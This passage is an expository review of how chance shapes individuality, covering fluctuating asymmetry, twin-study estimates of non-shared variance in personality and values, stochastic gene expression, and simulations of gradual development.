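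*How reproducible are the measurements of leaf fluctuating asymmetry?* reports, however, that more than half of the 28 studies one review used as examples did not find the expected increase in asymmetry under natural stress. It also describes an analysis of 18 woody plant species growing near 18 sources of pollution, which found that pollution had no overall effect on asymmetry. The assistants who measured the leaves did not know where the leaves came from or what the researchers expected.

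Each measurement requires small judgments, so it matters that the measurer doesn't know the expected result. Kozlov (2024), in *Blind measurements did not confirm effects of forest fragmentation on fluctuating asymmetry*, remeasured photographs from a study that had reported more asymmetrical forewings in a tropical butterfly at forest edges, where conditions are stressful, than in the interior. Kozlov replaced the labels with random numbers and measured every wing twice. The asymmetry was real, since left and right wings differed 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as two measurements of the same wing. But it was no greater at the forest edge, where it averaged 0.77 percent for wing length and 1.02 percent for width, compared with 0.82 and 1.38 percent in the interior.

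Kozlov could have missed a moderate effect, because each group had only 24 to 29 butterflies. The result also does not establish that expectation biased the original measurements. The discrepancy could have come from wings that were missing the points needed for measurement, since the original data included approximations for them, which Kozlov left out. But both differences were in the opposite direction from the one the original study reported, so the photographs do not support its claim.

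### Why different body parts rarely agree

In the crayfish, asymmetry in smell hairs was unrelated to asymmetry in taste bristles. This doesn't settle whether stability is a general quality of an animal, so that one with uneven antennae also tends to have uneven legs, because the comparison used signed scores. Two traits could be equally imprecise without leaning toward the same side, so a test of general stability has to ignore the signs and compare only the size of the asymmetries.

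Even if animals differ in developmental stability, the asymmetries of different traits should correlate only weakly, because a single left-right difference is a poor measure of an animal's stability. By chance, an unstable animal may have matching legs and a stable one an unusually large mismatch. For example, the standard deviation of left-right differences might vary between individuals by 20 percent around its average. If every trait follows a bell curve and reflects this stability perfectly, the unsigned asymmetries of two independent traits will correlate at only about 0.06. Averaging the asymmetries of ten such traits would produce a score with a repeatability of about 0.4.

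Researchers who use asymmetry can therefore reply that many negative results come from studies with too few animals or too few traits. Palmer, who criticized the field's methods, also argued against abandoning a hypothesis because of occasional failures, particularly when the tests were not rigorous. Some researchers now make a more limited claim. *Pelvic Girdle Fluctuating Asymmetry in the Domestic Cat (Felis catus)* treats asymmetry as an indicator of stability that reflects many influences, and cautions against reading it as a response to one stressor or a direct measure of disturbance.

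This defense is reasonable for comparisons between large groups of animals. It does little to support the claim that asymmetry reveals an individual's quality, because the calculation used to explain the weak correlations also implies that one animal's score on one trait is nearly useless. It also cannot explain the negative results from blind measurements of many plant species, where small samples are less likely to be the problem.

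The finding about inheritance is more secure. An animal whose right side happens to be larger should not pass that bias on, and attempts to breed fruit flies whose bristles or simple eyes were larger on a chosen side have failed. Studies of fly bristles, mouse teeth and stickleback spines suggest that the amount of asymmetry is sometimes heritable, although other studies found no such inheritance. Similarly, the genes of the flies in the Y-maze influenced how strongly they preferred to turn one way but had almost no influence on which way.

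### Symmetry and behavior

Left-right differences are most relevant to behavior when the measured structure helps produce that behavior, as with the visual neurons of flies. The nerve cells of each smell hair on a crayfish connect individually to the brain, so a chance difference in the number of hairs could also alter how the brain develops. Vogt and colleagues suggest that such differences may affect how well an animal performs, but did not test this. In flies, however, differences in leg length did not predict which way an animal turned in the Y-maze, even though flies turn with their legs.

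Behavior can also cause asymmetry. In a young lobster, the claw it uses more becomes the crusher and prevents the other from becoming one. Human arm bones grow stronger with use, so a difference between a person's arms may reflect handedness instead of noise. Van Dongen raised this problem in a 2018 paper. According to its title, human bodily asymmetry is linked to behavioral lateralization, the preference for one side in actions such as reaching, and may not reliably reflect developmental instability.

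Most of the behaviors that researchers measured in clones, such as a molly's usual swimming speed, are traits of the whole animal rather than of one side. A chance event that affected both sides of a fish's body equally could make it swim faster than its clone-mates but leave its fins perfectly matched. Comparing the fish's two sides would not reveal that event, so estimating how much chance contributes to such behavior still requires comparing genetically identical individuals.

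## Identical twins: personality, attitudes and values

Identical twins are the only people who have practically the same genome, because both develop from one fertilized egg. Researchers cannot rear them in matched compartments, as they did with Amazon mollies, so twins differ through their experiences as well as through chance. But twins are the only genetically identical individuals who can tell researchers what they value or how they judge right and wrong.

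### Two kinds of twins and three sources of difference

Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The classical twin design compares how alike identical twins are with how alike fraternal twins are, to divide a trait's variance among genes, shared environment and non-shared environment. Shared environment is whatever makes twins who grow up together alike, such as their parents' income. Non-shared environment is everything that makes them differ. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology*, which uses the method to study language problems, includes random biological noise during development and measurement error in this category, along with experience.

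The arithmetic is close to the one Wright used for litter-mates in guinea pigs:

identical-twin correlation = genetic share + shared-environment share

fraternal-twin correlation = ½ × genetic share + shared-environment share

The three shares add up to 1, so the two correlations are enough to calculate all of them:

genetic share = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

shared-environment share = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

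non-shared share = 1 − identical-twin correlation

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, the trait's heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations, or 0.5. The shared-environment share is the identical-twin correlation minus the heritability, or zero, and the non-shared share is the remaining 0.5.

The first two results depend on several assumptions, including that the effects of genes add up and that people do not choose partners who resemble them. The estimate of the non-shared component is more robust because it depends only on the identical twins.

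It is also inflated by measurement error. Suppose the questionnaire has a repeatability of 0.8, so that one person's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8. Error and passing moods then account for 0.2 of the variance, and only 0.3 of the original 0.5 reflects lasting differences between the twins. As a share of the lasting variance alone, this is

corrected non-shared share = 1 − (identical-twin correlation ÷ repeatability)

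or 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8, which is about 0.38. With a repeatability of 0.5 the corrected share would be zero.

*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a study of how much people care about the next generation, shows how measurement error lowers the correlation between identical twins. The twins' answers to its six individual questions correlated at 0.21 on average, but their average scores across all six correlated at 0.28 because averaging removed some of the error.

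Few twin studies question the same people twice. Most rely on internal consistency, which measures how well a person's answers to different questions on one scale agree on a single occasion. It detects careless or confusing answers but not a bad mood that affects the whole questionnaire, so a share corrected this way can still include temporary differences.

### Fifty years of twin studies

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, nearly all the classical twin research published between 1958 and 2012. The table gives some of its average correlations and the shares calculated from them with the formulas above.

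| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genetic share | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Higher-level cognition | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | About 0 | 0.53 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

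Averaged across all traits, the original studies reported a lower genetic share (0.49) and a higher share for the common environment (0.17) than the formulas give. Polderman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how researchers choose a statistical model after looking at their correlations. The choice hardly affects the share for the non-shared environment, which is 0.34 in the published estimates and 0.36 by the formulas.

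About half of the variance in personality is non-shared, meaning that it is found within pairs of identical twins who grew up together. If scores follow a bell curve, the ratio of the typical difference between twins to that between strangers is the square root of the non-shared fraction. Identical twins therefore differ in measured personality about 73 percent as much as strangers do, compared with 30 percent for height. Part of this contrast is due to measurement error, because questionnaires are less reliable than tape measures. If personality questionnaires had a repeatability of 0.8, correcting for this error would reduce the non-shared fraction to about 0.41, and twins would differ about 64 percent as much as strangers.

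It is less certain how much of the resemblance comes from genes. *Heritability of personality*, another meta-analysis, found an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in studies of families and adopted children. The gap could arise because identical twins share whole combinations of genes that other relatives do not, or because they are treated more similarly. The measured differences between identical twins are the same under either explanation.

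### Personal values in children and adults

Most research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of ten basic values, which include benevolence (caring for the people in one's life) and power (status and control over others). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people who hold each value, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to themselves.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, 2016) gave a shortened version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire to German twins aged 7 to 11, including 138 identical pairs, and to their parents. They subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores so that a child who agreed with everything would not seem to hold every value strongly. Schermer, Feather and colleagues (*Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the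 Portrait Values Questionnaire*, 2008) gave the full version to Australian twins aged 18 to 33, including 133 identical pairs.

The table shows the seven values that can be compared across the two studies. For children, the non-shared portions of variance come from a model that also uses data from fraternal twins and parents, so they differ slightly from 1 minus the correlation. For adults, the portions come from the formulas above, with internal consistency in place of repeatability.

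| Value | Children: identical-twin correlation | Children: non-shared share before and after correction | Adults: identical-twin correlation | Adults: non-shared share before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 0.57, 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.67, 0.55 |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 0.62, 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.56, 0.37 |
| Security | 0.19 | 0.85, 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.68, 0.48 |
| Power | 0.40 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.62 |
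| Hedonism | 0.26 | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.77, 0.70 |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 0.68, 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.80, 0.71 |
| Self-direction | 0.37 | 0.56, 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.71, 0.57 |

Internal consistency averaged about 0.7 in both studies, so measurement error accounts for about 0.3 of the total variance and more than two fifths of the variance between identical twins. Correcting for this error lowers the average non-shared share across these values from 0.66 to 0.51 in the children and from 0.71 to 0.57 in the adults, so slightly more than half of the remaining variance still separates the twins. The figures for single values are rough. For example, the 95 percent interval for the Australian correlation for power runs from 0.08 to 0.39.

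The correction can go badly wrong, as it does for tradition, another of the Australian scales. Identical twins correlated at 0.52, but the scale's internal consistency was only 0.51, so the formula puts the non-shared part of the variance slightly below zero. A scale that covers several distinct ideas can have low internal consistency even if people answer it the same way every time. Internal consistency then understates the scale's reliability, and dividing by it removes real differences between twins along with measurement error.

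The problem is worse when people have to rank values. Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011), in *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, asked Canadian twins, including 93 identical pairs, to put two lists of 18 values in order of importance. Across seven groups of values, the correlations between identical twins ranged from 0.37 for enjoyment to 0.68 for prosocial values. These correlations are mostly higher than the Australian ones, and the shares of variance attributed to non-shared environment are correspondingly lower, from 0.32 to 0.63. Internal consistency was low, from 0.17 to 0.52, partly because moving one value up a list pushes others down, so it would make no sense to use it to correct the correlations for measurement error. The twins would have to rank the values again to show how much of the difference within pairs lasts.

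Twins differ in their values from an early age. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2016) gave a picture-based survey to 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. They attributed 81 percent of the variance in openness to change to the non-shared environment, without correcting for error. For each of the other three groups of values, they attributed 29 to 47 percent of the variance to genes.

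The influence of the home is less certain. Under the formulas, the pooled correlations for social values put the shared environment's contribution at a third of the variance, but the estimate for fraternal twins is imprecise. Kandler and colleagues found that parents' values had almost no effect on their children's values once shared genes were accounted for. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found that the shared environment generally mattered less than genes and that non-shared influences contributed to every value.

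### Religion, politics and moral judgment

The evidence on religion varies with what the researchers measured. Schermer, Vernon and colleagues cite a study by Waller and colleagues of twins raised together or apart, which attributed 52 percent of the variation in religious values to genes. Schermer, Feather and colleagues cite another, by Harris and colleagues, in which genes explained only 17 percent of the variation in how highly people ranked salvation, obedience and forgiveness, and the shared environment also had a significant effect. Genes, the shared environment and the non-shared environment together account for all the variation, so the first result limits the non-shared share, which includes measurement error, to 48 percent. The second result allows a much larger non-shared share but does not show that there is one. Polderman and colleagues list religion and spirituality among the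 traits for which the shared environment seems to matter substantially, which is unsurprising because parents teach religion deliberately.

Heritability estimates for political attitudes vary with how well informed people are. Kalmoe and Johnson (2021) used Minnesota Twin Study data to estimate the heritability of social and political conservatism at 57 percent overall, 74 percent among the best-informed fifth of people and 29 percent among the less-informed half. The non-shared component can therefore account for at most 26 percent of the variation among the best-informed fifth, but up to 71 percent among the less-informed half.

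Kalmoe and Johnson propose that knowledge of politics allows genetic predispositions to develop into attitudes. Measurement error could produce a similar pattern, because people who rarely think about politics may answer more haphazardly, which lowers the correlation between twins. If so, some of the apparent individuality of less informed people would disappear if researchers asked them again.

A dispute about moral judgment centered on whether people's answers stay the same over time. Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgments rest on at least five basic concerns, including harm, fairness and purity. The political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues questioned Australian twins twice, about 18 months apart, expecting to find that these concerns were heritable and stable. Smith says they "just didn't find much evidence of heritability or stability" in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's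 *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*.

If a person's moral scores change that much, differences between twins in a single survey are poor evidence of lasting individuality. But Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, replied on the website The Righteous Mind that the first survey's questionnaire was improvised, very short, and too poor to show anything about stability. A bad questionnaire would produce the same result even if people's morals were stable. Zakharin and Bates (2022) later analyzed Smith's data along with a German twin study, 2,020 people in all, and found significant heritability for two broad groups of moral concerns. This supports Haidt on inheritance, but it does not show how much of the difference between identical twins persists.

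### The search for causes

In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. They argued that researchers should look for experiences that siblings do not share, such as having different friends or being treated differently by their parents. An event that both twins live through, such as their parents' divorce, also counts as non-shared environment if it affects them differently.

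Plomin and Daniels also raised a "gloomy prospect", that the experiences that matter might be too accidental and particular to each child for any systematic study to find. In 2000, Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed the search for these experiences and found that measured differences in experience explained very little of how siblings differed. Turkheimer later named his blog after the gloomy prospect. In *The Heritability of Everything* (2015), he described himself as ambivalent about the large meta-analysis by Polderman and colleagues.

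The geneticist Kevin Mitchell attributes much of the unexplained difference to chance in brain development. In his account, the genome contains rules by which an embryo organizes itself but no complete plan of the brain's wiring, so two embryos with the same rules will develop somewhat different brains. He told Quanta Magazine that chance might explain as much as 50 percent of the variation in some traits. The experiments on flies make this mechanism credible because researchers altered the flies' wiring and saw their behavior change.

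For personality, however, a 50 percent contribution from developmental noise is hard to reconcile with the twin data. The non-shared component is 0.53 of the variance before correction for measurement error, which would leave only 0.03 for measurement error and experience combined. For values such as hedonism and stimulation, the corrected component in the Australian adults is large enough to allow a 50 percent contribution, but only if experience has little effect on these values.

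Mitchell concedes that critics can always attribute such variation to "some environmental factor that you didn't know about". Researchers have failed to find important experiences, but many minor ones could still contribute. If a hundred independent experiences each explained 0.3 percent of the variance in a value, together they would explain 30 percent. Each would correlate with the value at only about 0.05, far too weakly to detect in a study with 133 identical pairs. Researchers also measure experiences imperfectly, often by asking people to remember their childhood, which makes real effects look smaller.

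Kandler and colleagues favor experience as the explanation for values. They mention friends, romantic partners and individual events, and cite studies in which people's values changed after important life events. They did not measure these experiences in the twins they studied. Even a correlation between values and friends would be ambiguous, because a twin who already cares more about excitement may seek out more adventurous friends.

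Polderman and colleagues found that identical twins resemble each other less after adolescence, which is some evidence that accumulating separate experiences make them differ. A chance difference that arose before birth and had a constant effect would not produce this decline. But as with the mice in the shared enclosure, chance differences that take effect only later could. The pooled studies also mostly measured different twins at different ages, with different questionnaires.

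The corrected non-shared share is therefore best read as an upper limit on the contribution of developmental noise. The animal experiments make it likely that noise contributes something in humans, but they cannot show how much it contributes to differences in people's values.

### Genetic differences between identical twins

Identical twins begin with the same genome, but copying errors accumulate from the first cell divisions. According to research summarized by Leao and colleagues, about three new mutations arise per division in the first three divisions and about one per division after that. If each new cell gains three mutations in each early division, it will carry about nine after the third.

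If such a mutation arose before the embryo split, it may be present in some cells of both twins, or in only one twin if all the cells carrying it went to the same side. If it arose after the split, only one twin will have it, usually in just some tissues. A mutation confined to the brain may not show up in a blood sample.

A few mutations in a genome of about three billion letters are unlikely to explain the differences between most twins, because most mutations have little or no effect. In rare pairs, a single harmful mutation could have a large effect. Leao and colleagues describe malformations of the cerebral cortex caused by mutations in some of a person's brain cells.

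Twins with the same DNA can also differ. Quanta Magazine notes that they have different fingerprints, and that a mutation both twins carry may cause a disorder in only one. Human females, like female armadillos, silence one X chromosome at random in each cell of the early embryo, so identical sisters may use their mother's and father's copies in different proportions.

### Upbringing, self-report and culture

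The twin formulas assume that the environmental influences on a trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If parents treat identical twins more alike and this makes them more similar, the formulas will count the effect as genetic. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations for why twins resemble each other politically and found little support for them. To address the broader criticism that such estimates rely only on twins, *Not by Twins Alone* (Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, 2010) added parents and other siblings to the analysis. It also allowed for measurement error.

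If this assumption is wrong, the estimated genetic share would change, but the measured gap between identical twins would not. That gap might still be unusual, because twins who grow up together may influence each other and become more alike than two clones who had never met. Other twins may try to be different because people keep comparing them.

Nearly all the evidence on values comes from self-reports. Twins who would behave identically in a moral dilemma may interpret "very much like me" differently, and if each does so consistently, this will look like a lasting difference in values even in repeated tests. Ratings by other people have problems too, since a mother who rates both twins may exaggerate or overlook the contrast between them. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, asked South Korean mothers to rate the helpfulness of 514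 pairs of twins aged 2 to 9, and attributed 45 percent of the variance to the non-shared environment.

The Korean study is one of few from outside the West. Of the studies that Polderman and colleagues pooled, 34 percent used American twins, 5 percent came from Asia, 0.5 percent from South America and 0.2 percent from Africa. The principal studies of values come from Germany, Australia, Canada and Israel. The shares of variation attributed to genes and to each kind of environment could be quite different elsewhere, because they depend on how much people in a society vary. Where families differ sharply in religion and children seldom leave their parents' faith, the shared environment will explain more of the variation in religious values and the non-shared environment less, even if chance affects each child just as much.

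## How chance differences grow or fade during development

Twin studies can set an upper limit on the contribution of chance, but they do not show how chance makes two bodies or brains differ. Experiments on single cells show where these differences begin. Random collisions determine when a regulating molecule reaches its gene, and a cell may have too few such molecules for the variation in timing to average out. Raj and van Oudenaarden (2008), in *Stochastic gene expression and its consequences*, describe mammalian cells that produced transcripts (working copies) of an inserted gene in rare but large bursts.

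### Two colors in one bacterium

Elowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell*, measured this noise by giving the bacterium *Escherichia coli* two extra genes, one for a cyan fluorescent protein and one for a yellow one. Both genes had the same control sequence. Anything that affects the whole cell, such as a shortage of the machinery that reads genes, should dim both colors together. Elowitz and colleagues call this extrinsic noise. Random events at a single gene make one color brighter than the other within the same cell, and they call this intrinsic noise. They express each as a standard deviation divided by the average brightness, and the squares add up:

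total noise² = intrinsic noise² + extrinsic noise²

| Condition | Average brightness | Intrinsic noise | Extrinsic noise | Total noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain without the repressor | 1.00 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Strain with the repressor | 0.03 | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| The second strain after a chemical inactivates the repressor | 1.00 | 6.3% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

The repressor, a protein that blocks both genes, cut their output to 3 percent, and both kinds of noise rose about fivefold. Intrinsic noise rose because the cells made fewer transcripts, so each random event mattered more. Extrinsic noise probably rose because some cells had more repressor than others. The noise fell again when a chemical inactivated the repressor, so permanent differences between the strains cannot explain most of the increase. Deleting one gene that helps cells copy their DNA also substantially increased intrinsic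 noise in several strains.

Holding reports in *Gene expression is noisy* that Jonathan Raser and Erin O'Shea used the same two-color method in yeast and thought such noise could explain why identical twins have different fingerprints. An experiment on yeast can only make this explanation plausible. According to Raj and van Oudenaarden, intrinsic fluctuations in bacteria last less than 9 minutes and extrinsic ones about 40 minutes, roughly the time between cell divisions. Fluctuations this brief cannot make two animals differ for life unless something preserves or enlarges them.

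### How a brief fluctuation can become permanent

In the roundworm *C. elegans*, a gene that activates itself can turn a temporary difference into a permanent one. The worm's 20 intestinal cells all descend from one cell of the early embryo. The gene *elt-2* commits cells to becoming intestine and, once active, keeps itself active. Embryos with certain mutations in *skn-1*, a gene that acts earlier, usually fail to form intestinal cells, but some with the same mutation do form them.

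To find out why, Raj, Rifkin and colleagues made individual transcripts glow and counted them in hundreds of embryos (*Variability in gene expression underlies incomplete penetrance*, 2010). In normal worms, several intermediate genes relay the signal from *skn-1* to *elt-2*. The mutations nearly silence most of these genes, so the activation of *elt-2* depends largely on *end-1*. The standard deviation of the *end-1* transcript count was 16 percent of the average in normal embryos but 60 to 68 percent in the mutants.

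*Elt-2* was either on or off in the mutants, and it turned on only in embryos with enough *end-1* transcripts. The threshold was about 250 transcripts in two strains and 143 in a third. In the first two strains, an embryo with 240 transcripts could therefore develop very differently from one with 260. More embryos turned on *elt-2* in the third strain, even though Raj and colleagues found no significant difference in *end-1* counts between the strains. The same amount of molecular noise can thus have different effects, depending on how the rest of the embryo responds.

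This evidence is correlational, so Raj and colleagues also reduced the activity of a gene that helps keep *end-1* switched off. *End-1* then varied less, and nearly every mutant embryo past the 100-cell stage had some *elt-2* activity. This supports their explanation but does not isolate the effect of variability, because the treatment also raised the average amount of *end-1*.

Chance is part of normal development in the fruit fly's eye. The eye consists of about 800 small units, each with a light-sensing cell called R7. Some R7 cells detect shorter ultraviolet wavelengths and others longer ones. *Stochastic spineless expression creates the retinal mosaic for colour vision* (Wernet, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2006) traced the difference to a gene called *spineless*, which is active in a random subset of R7 cells. Each R7 cell has about a 67 percent chance of turning the gene on, according to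 *Transcriptional priming and chromatin regulation during stochastic cell fate specification* (Ordway, Helt and Johnston, 2024).

All future R7 cells briefly turn on *spineless* early on, which loosens the tightly packed DNA around the gene. The gene then turns off. The DNA apparently stays loose in some cells and packs tightly again in others, and only cells with loose DNA can turn *spineless* back on as they mature. The packing of the DNA preserves the outcome of the random choice.

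If 800 cells choose independently, the standard deviation of the share with active *spineless* is √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 800), or about 1.7 percentage points, so nearly all eyes should have a share between 64 and 70 percent. But any two eyes would differ at about 44 percent of matching positions, because the chance that exactly one cell in a matching pair has active *spineless* is 2 × 0.67 × 0.33. The genome can therefore reliably set the proportion without determining the type of any particular cell. Ordway and colleagues report that most of 203 wild-caught strains had a share near 67 percent, and that flies with unusual shares have different color preferences.

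Fly species differ in how random this mosaic is. *Patterning the insect eye* compares three species whose mosaics are random, partly ordered and highly ordered, and reproduces all three patterns with one mathematical model of a switch. Where the layout is random, later development can accommodate it. *Imprecision in Vision* describes cells deeper in the fly's visual system that connect preferentially to one type of unit, wherever those units are.

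### Three models of a developing trait

Most behavioral traits are not simple switches. Their development is easier to understand with a model in which a trait changes a little at a time. Suppose that a group of clone-mates start out identical and that each animal's activity receives one random push a day. The pushes average zero, have a variance of 1, and are independent of one another and of the animal's current activity. Let k be the fraction of an animal's deviation from the group average that carries over to the next day:

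new deviation = k × old deviation + random push

Multiplying a deviation by k multiplies its variance by k², and the variances of independent causes add up, so

new variance = k² × old variance + push variance

If k is below 1, a restoring force pulls each animal back toward the average. The variance stops growing once the pull removes as much each day as the pushes add:

final variance = push variance ÷ (1 − k²)

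With k = 0.8, the variance settles at 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.78.

If k is exactly 1, there is no force in either direction, and each animal simply keeps whatever deviation it has. The variance grows in proportion to time:

variance after n days = n × push variance

If k is above 1, deviations reinforce themselves, as Bierbach and colleagues suggest may have happened with tiny early differences between their fish. The variance then grows exponentially:

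variance after n days = push variance × ((k²)ⁿ − 1) ÷ (k² − 1)

| | Restoring force (k = 0.8) | No force (k = 1) | Self-reinforcement (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance after 1 day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance after 5 days | 2.5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| Variance after 10 days | 2.7 | 10 | 84.9 |
| Variance after 20 days | 2.8 | 20 | 3,338 |
| Share of day-20 variance due to the first five pushes | 0.1% | 25% | 84% |
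| Correlation between day 10 and day 20 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

All three columns use the same pushes, so the large differences in variance come entirely from how deviations change afterward. A push of 1 on the first day shrinks to about 0.01 by day 20 under the restoring force, but grows to about 32 under self-reinforcement.

Under the restoring force, the animals differ on any given day, but the differences do not last. An animal's activity on day 10 is a poor predictor of its activity on day 20. Lasting individuality therefore requires a restoring force that is weak or absent for at least part of development. It does not require self-reinforcement, since the correlation between the two days is already 0.71 without it.

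Differences between animals cannot grow exponentially for long, because traits have limits, such as a gene being fully active or a crayfish ranking first in its tank. When self-reinforcing traits reach these limits, animals end up at one extreme or the other, much as the mutant worm embryos had *elt-2* either on or off.

### A reliable body plan with variable details

Chance differences can fade in some traits of an animal and grow in others. Marbled crayfish from one clutch have the same organs and similar numbers of sensory hairs but very different weights. Hair counts behave as if something pulled them back toward a typical value, while early differences in weight seem to reinforce themselves.

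Canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite disturbances, corresponds to the restoring force. A narrow spread alone does not demonstrate it, because the random pushes may simply have been small. Stronger evidence comes from removing a suspected source of damping and seeing whether the spread increases, as the *skn-1* mutations did in the worms. Raj and colleagues also examined worms that lacked only *end-3*, an intermediate gene whose role overlaps with that of *end-1*. Activation of *elt-2* became more erratic, and about 5 percent of such worms have no intestinal cells. In normal worms, having several routes to the same result apparently keeps fluctuations in any one route from changing the outcome.

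Negative feedback, in which a product limits its own production, is another form of damping. Raj and van Oudenaarden cite an experiment in which adding negative feedback to an artificial gene circuit made cells more alike.

The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. The walls of a valley return the ball to its course after a small disturbance, but where the valley forks, the same disturbance can send the ball into a different branch. So development can be reliable most of the time but sensitive to chance at a few critical moments. Natural selection may sometimes favor this sensitivity, because varied behavior may be a form of bet-hedging against a changing environment, as *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* notes.

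### Patterns with an unpredictable layout

Spots and stripes can form when a process reinforces itself over short distances and is suppressed over longer ones. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1952 that chemicals that react and spread through tissue could produce patterns this way. In a common version of the model, one chemical, the activator, promotes production of both itself and a second chemical, the inhibitor. The inhibitor suppresses the activator and spreads faster than it does.

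At first, both chemicals are almost evenly distributed. By chance, one place has slightly more activator, so it produces still more, and a peak begins to grow. The inhibitor made there spreads outward and prevents other peaks from forming nearby. Farther away, there is too little inhibitor to stop them, so other peaks can grow. Growth ends when inhibition balances production, leaving fairly evenly spaced spots.

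The rates at which the chemicals react and spread determine the spacing. If spots form about 2 millimeters apart, for example, a 20-millimeter strip of skin will have about ten of them in every clone-mate. Random fluctuations at the start determine where the spots fall, so one animal may have spots where another has gaps. The type of pattern can therefore be repeatable while its layout is not, as in the simulated gecko spots of Kiskowski and colleagues and perhaps in the marbling of the crayfish. The fly's eye also combines a repeatable feature with a random layout, but the type of each R7 cell is set individually, so the repeatable feature is the proportion of the two types, not the distance between them.

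*Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* suggests that brains could vary in a similar way. It discusses a model where brain activity settles for a while into one of several recurring states. Because the model draws these states at random, two animals could have the same general kind of brain activity but different particular states. This is only a possibility, since existing models have not examined which neural mechanisms produce individuality.

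### Individuality from gradual development

Ehlman, McNamara and colleagues argue in *Gradual development and chance beget individuality* that behavioral individuality needs no special explanation if an animal begins each stage of development where the previous stage left it and chance affects each stage. They tested this argument in simulations that all began with identical animals.

In the first simulation, which had no force, the trait of each of 500 animals took 100 random steps, each with a variance of 0.8. Ehlman and colleagues calculated repeatability over six consecutive steps at a time and found that it soon approached 1. This is because, under the variance formula, the variance among animals is about 40 at step 50, while one animal's trait has a variance of only about 0.9 over six steps.

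This value is much higher than in most studies of real animals, partly because the simulation has no measurement error or passing moods, and partly because the steps compared are so close together that the animals hardly change between them. Ehlman and colleagues found lower repeatability when they spaced the measurements further apart, and in this model animals' positions at steps 10 and 100 correlate at only 0.32.

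In the second simulation, the animals started at 0 and moved an average of 0.6 per step toward a target of 30, as when a young animal grows to its adult size. The random variation was the same as before. The average movement was the same for every animal, so it didn't affect the spread. By step 25, when the average was 15, their standard deviation was about 4.5. Once they reached the target, a restoring force kept them near it, and repeatability fell almost to zero.

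The third simulation replaced the fixed target with learning. Each animal lived in either a poor environment, where a full day of foraging yielded 0.75 food items on average, or a rich one, where it yielded 1.25. At first it considered the two equally likely. Each day it chose how much time to spend foraging and how much on other useful activities, then updated its belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

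new odds of a rich environment = old odds × (1.25 ÷ 0.75)^(items found) × e^(−0.5 × share of day spent foraging)

Suppose two clone-mates in the poor environment both forage for half of the first day. One happens to find two items, which raises its estimate of the probability that it is in the rich environment to 68 percent. The other finds nothing, and its estimate falls to 44 percent. If only the current day's payoff mattered, the best share of the day to spend foraging would equal this estimate, given the payoffs that Ehlman and colleagues chose. The first animal would then forage for 68 percent of the next day and the second for 44 percent, although their genes and environments are the same.

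More evidence eventually corrects such mistakes. Repeatability dropped in the rich environment, where the animals became certain which environment they were in, but stayed high in the poor one, where some remained uncertain to the end. Animals that expect little food forage less and so gather evidence more slowly, which may be why their differences lasted.

In the last simulation, finding food improved an animal's foraging skill, so early luck made further foraging more worthwhile and the animals diverged. Ehlman, Scherer and Wolf (2022) found in *Developmental feedbacks and the emergence of individuality* that increasing benefits from a trait lead to positive feedback and divergence, while decreasing benefits have the opposite effect.

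### Comparing the model with animals

The model predicts that individuality is strongest while a trait is still developing toward a target and declines once animals reach it. But chance differences that alter skill should persist.

The Amazon mollies filmed by Laskowski and colleagues fit part of this account. Their swimming speeds diverged over ten weeks, and each fish's future speed became easier to predict. The simplest version of the model, which has no force, produces both effects. Positions at steps 10 and 20 correlate at 0.71, while positions at steps 40 and 50 correlate at 0.89, because the accumulated differences become large relative to new changes. The greater predictability of older fish therefore does not require self-reinforcement.

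The simulations do not explain why the mollies already differed on their first day, because all the simulated animals were identical at birth. Starting the model in the embryo would solve this problem, but then learning about food could not cause the earliest differences.

Gallagher and colleagues found that the smell of a predator changed the mollies' average behavior but not how much individuals differed. The model is also consistent with this result, because a force that shifts every animal's behavior by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. But the model has no term for the mother's large influence on swimming speed.

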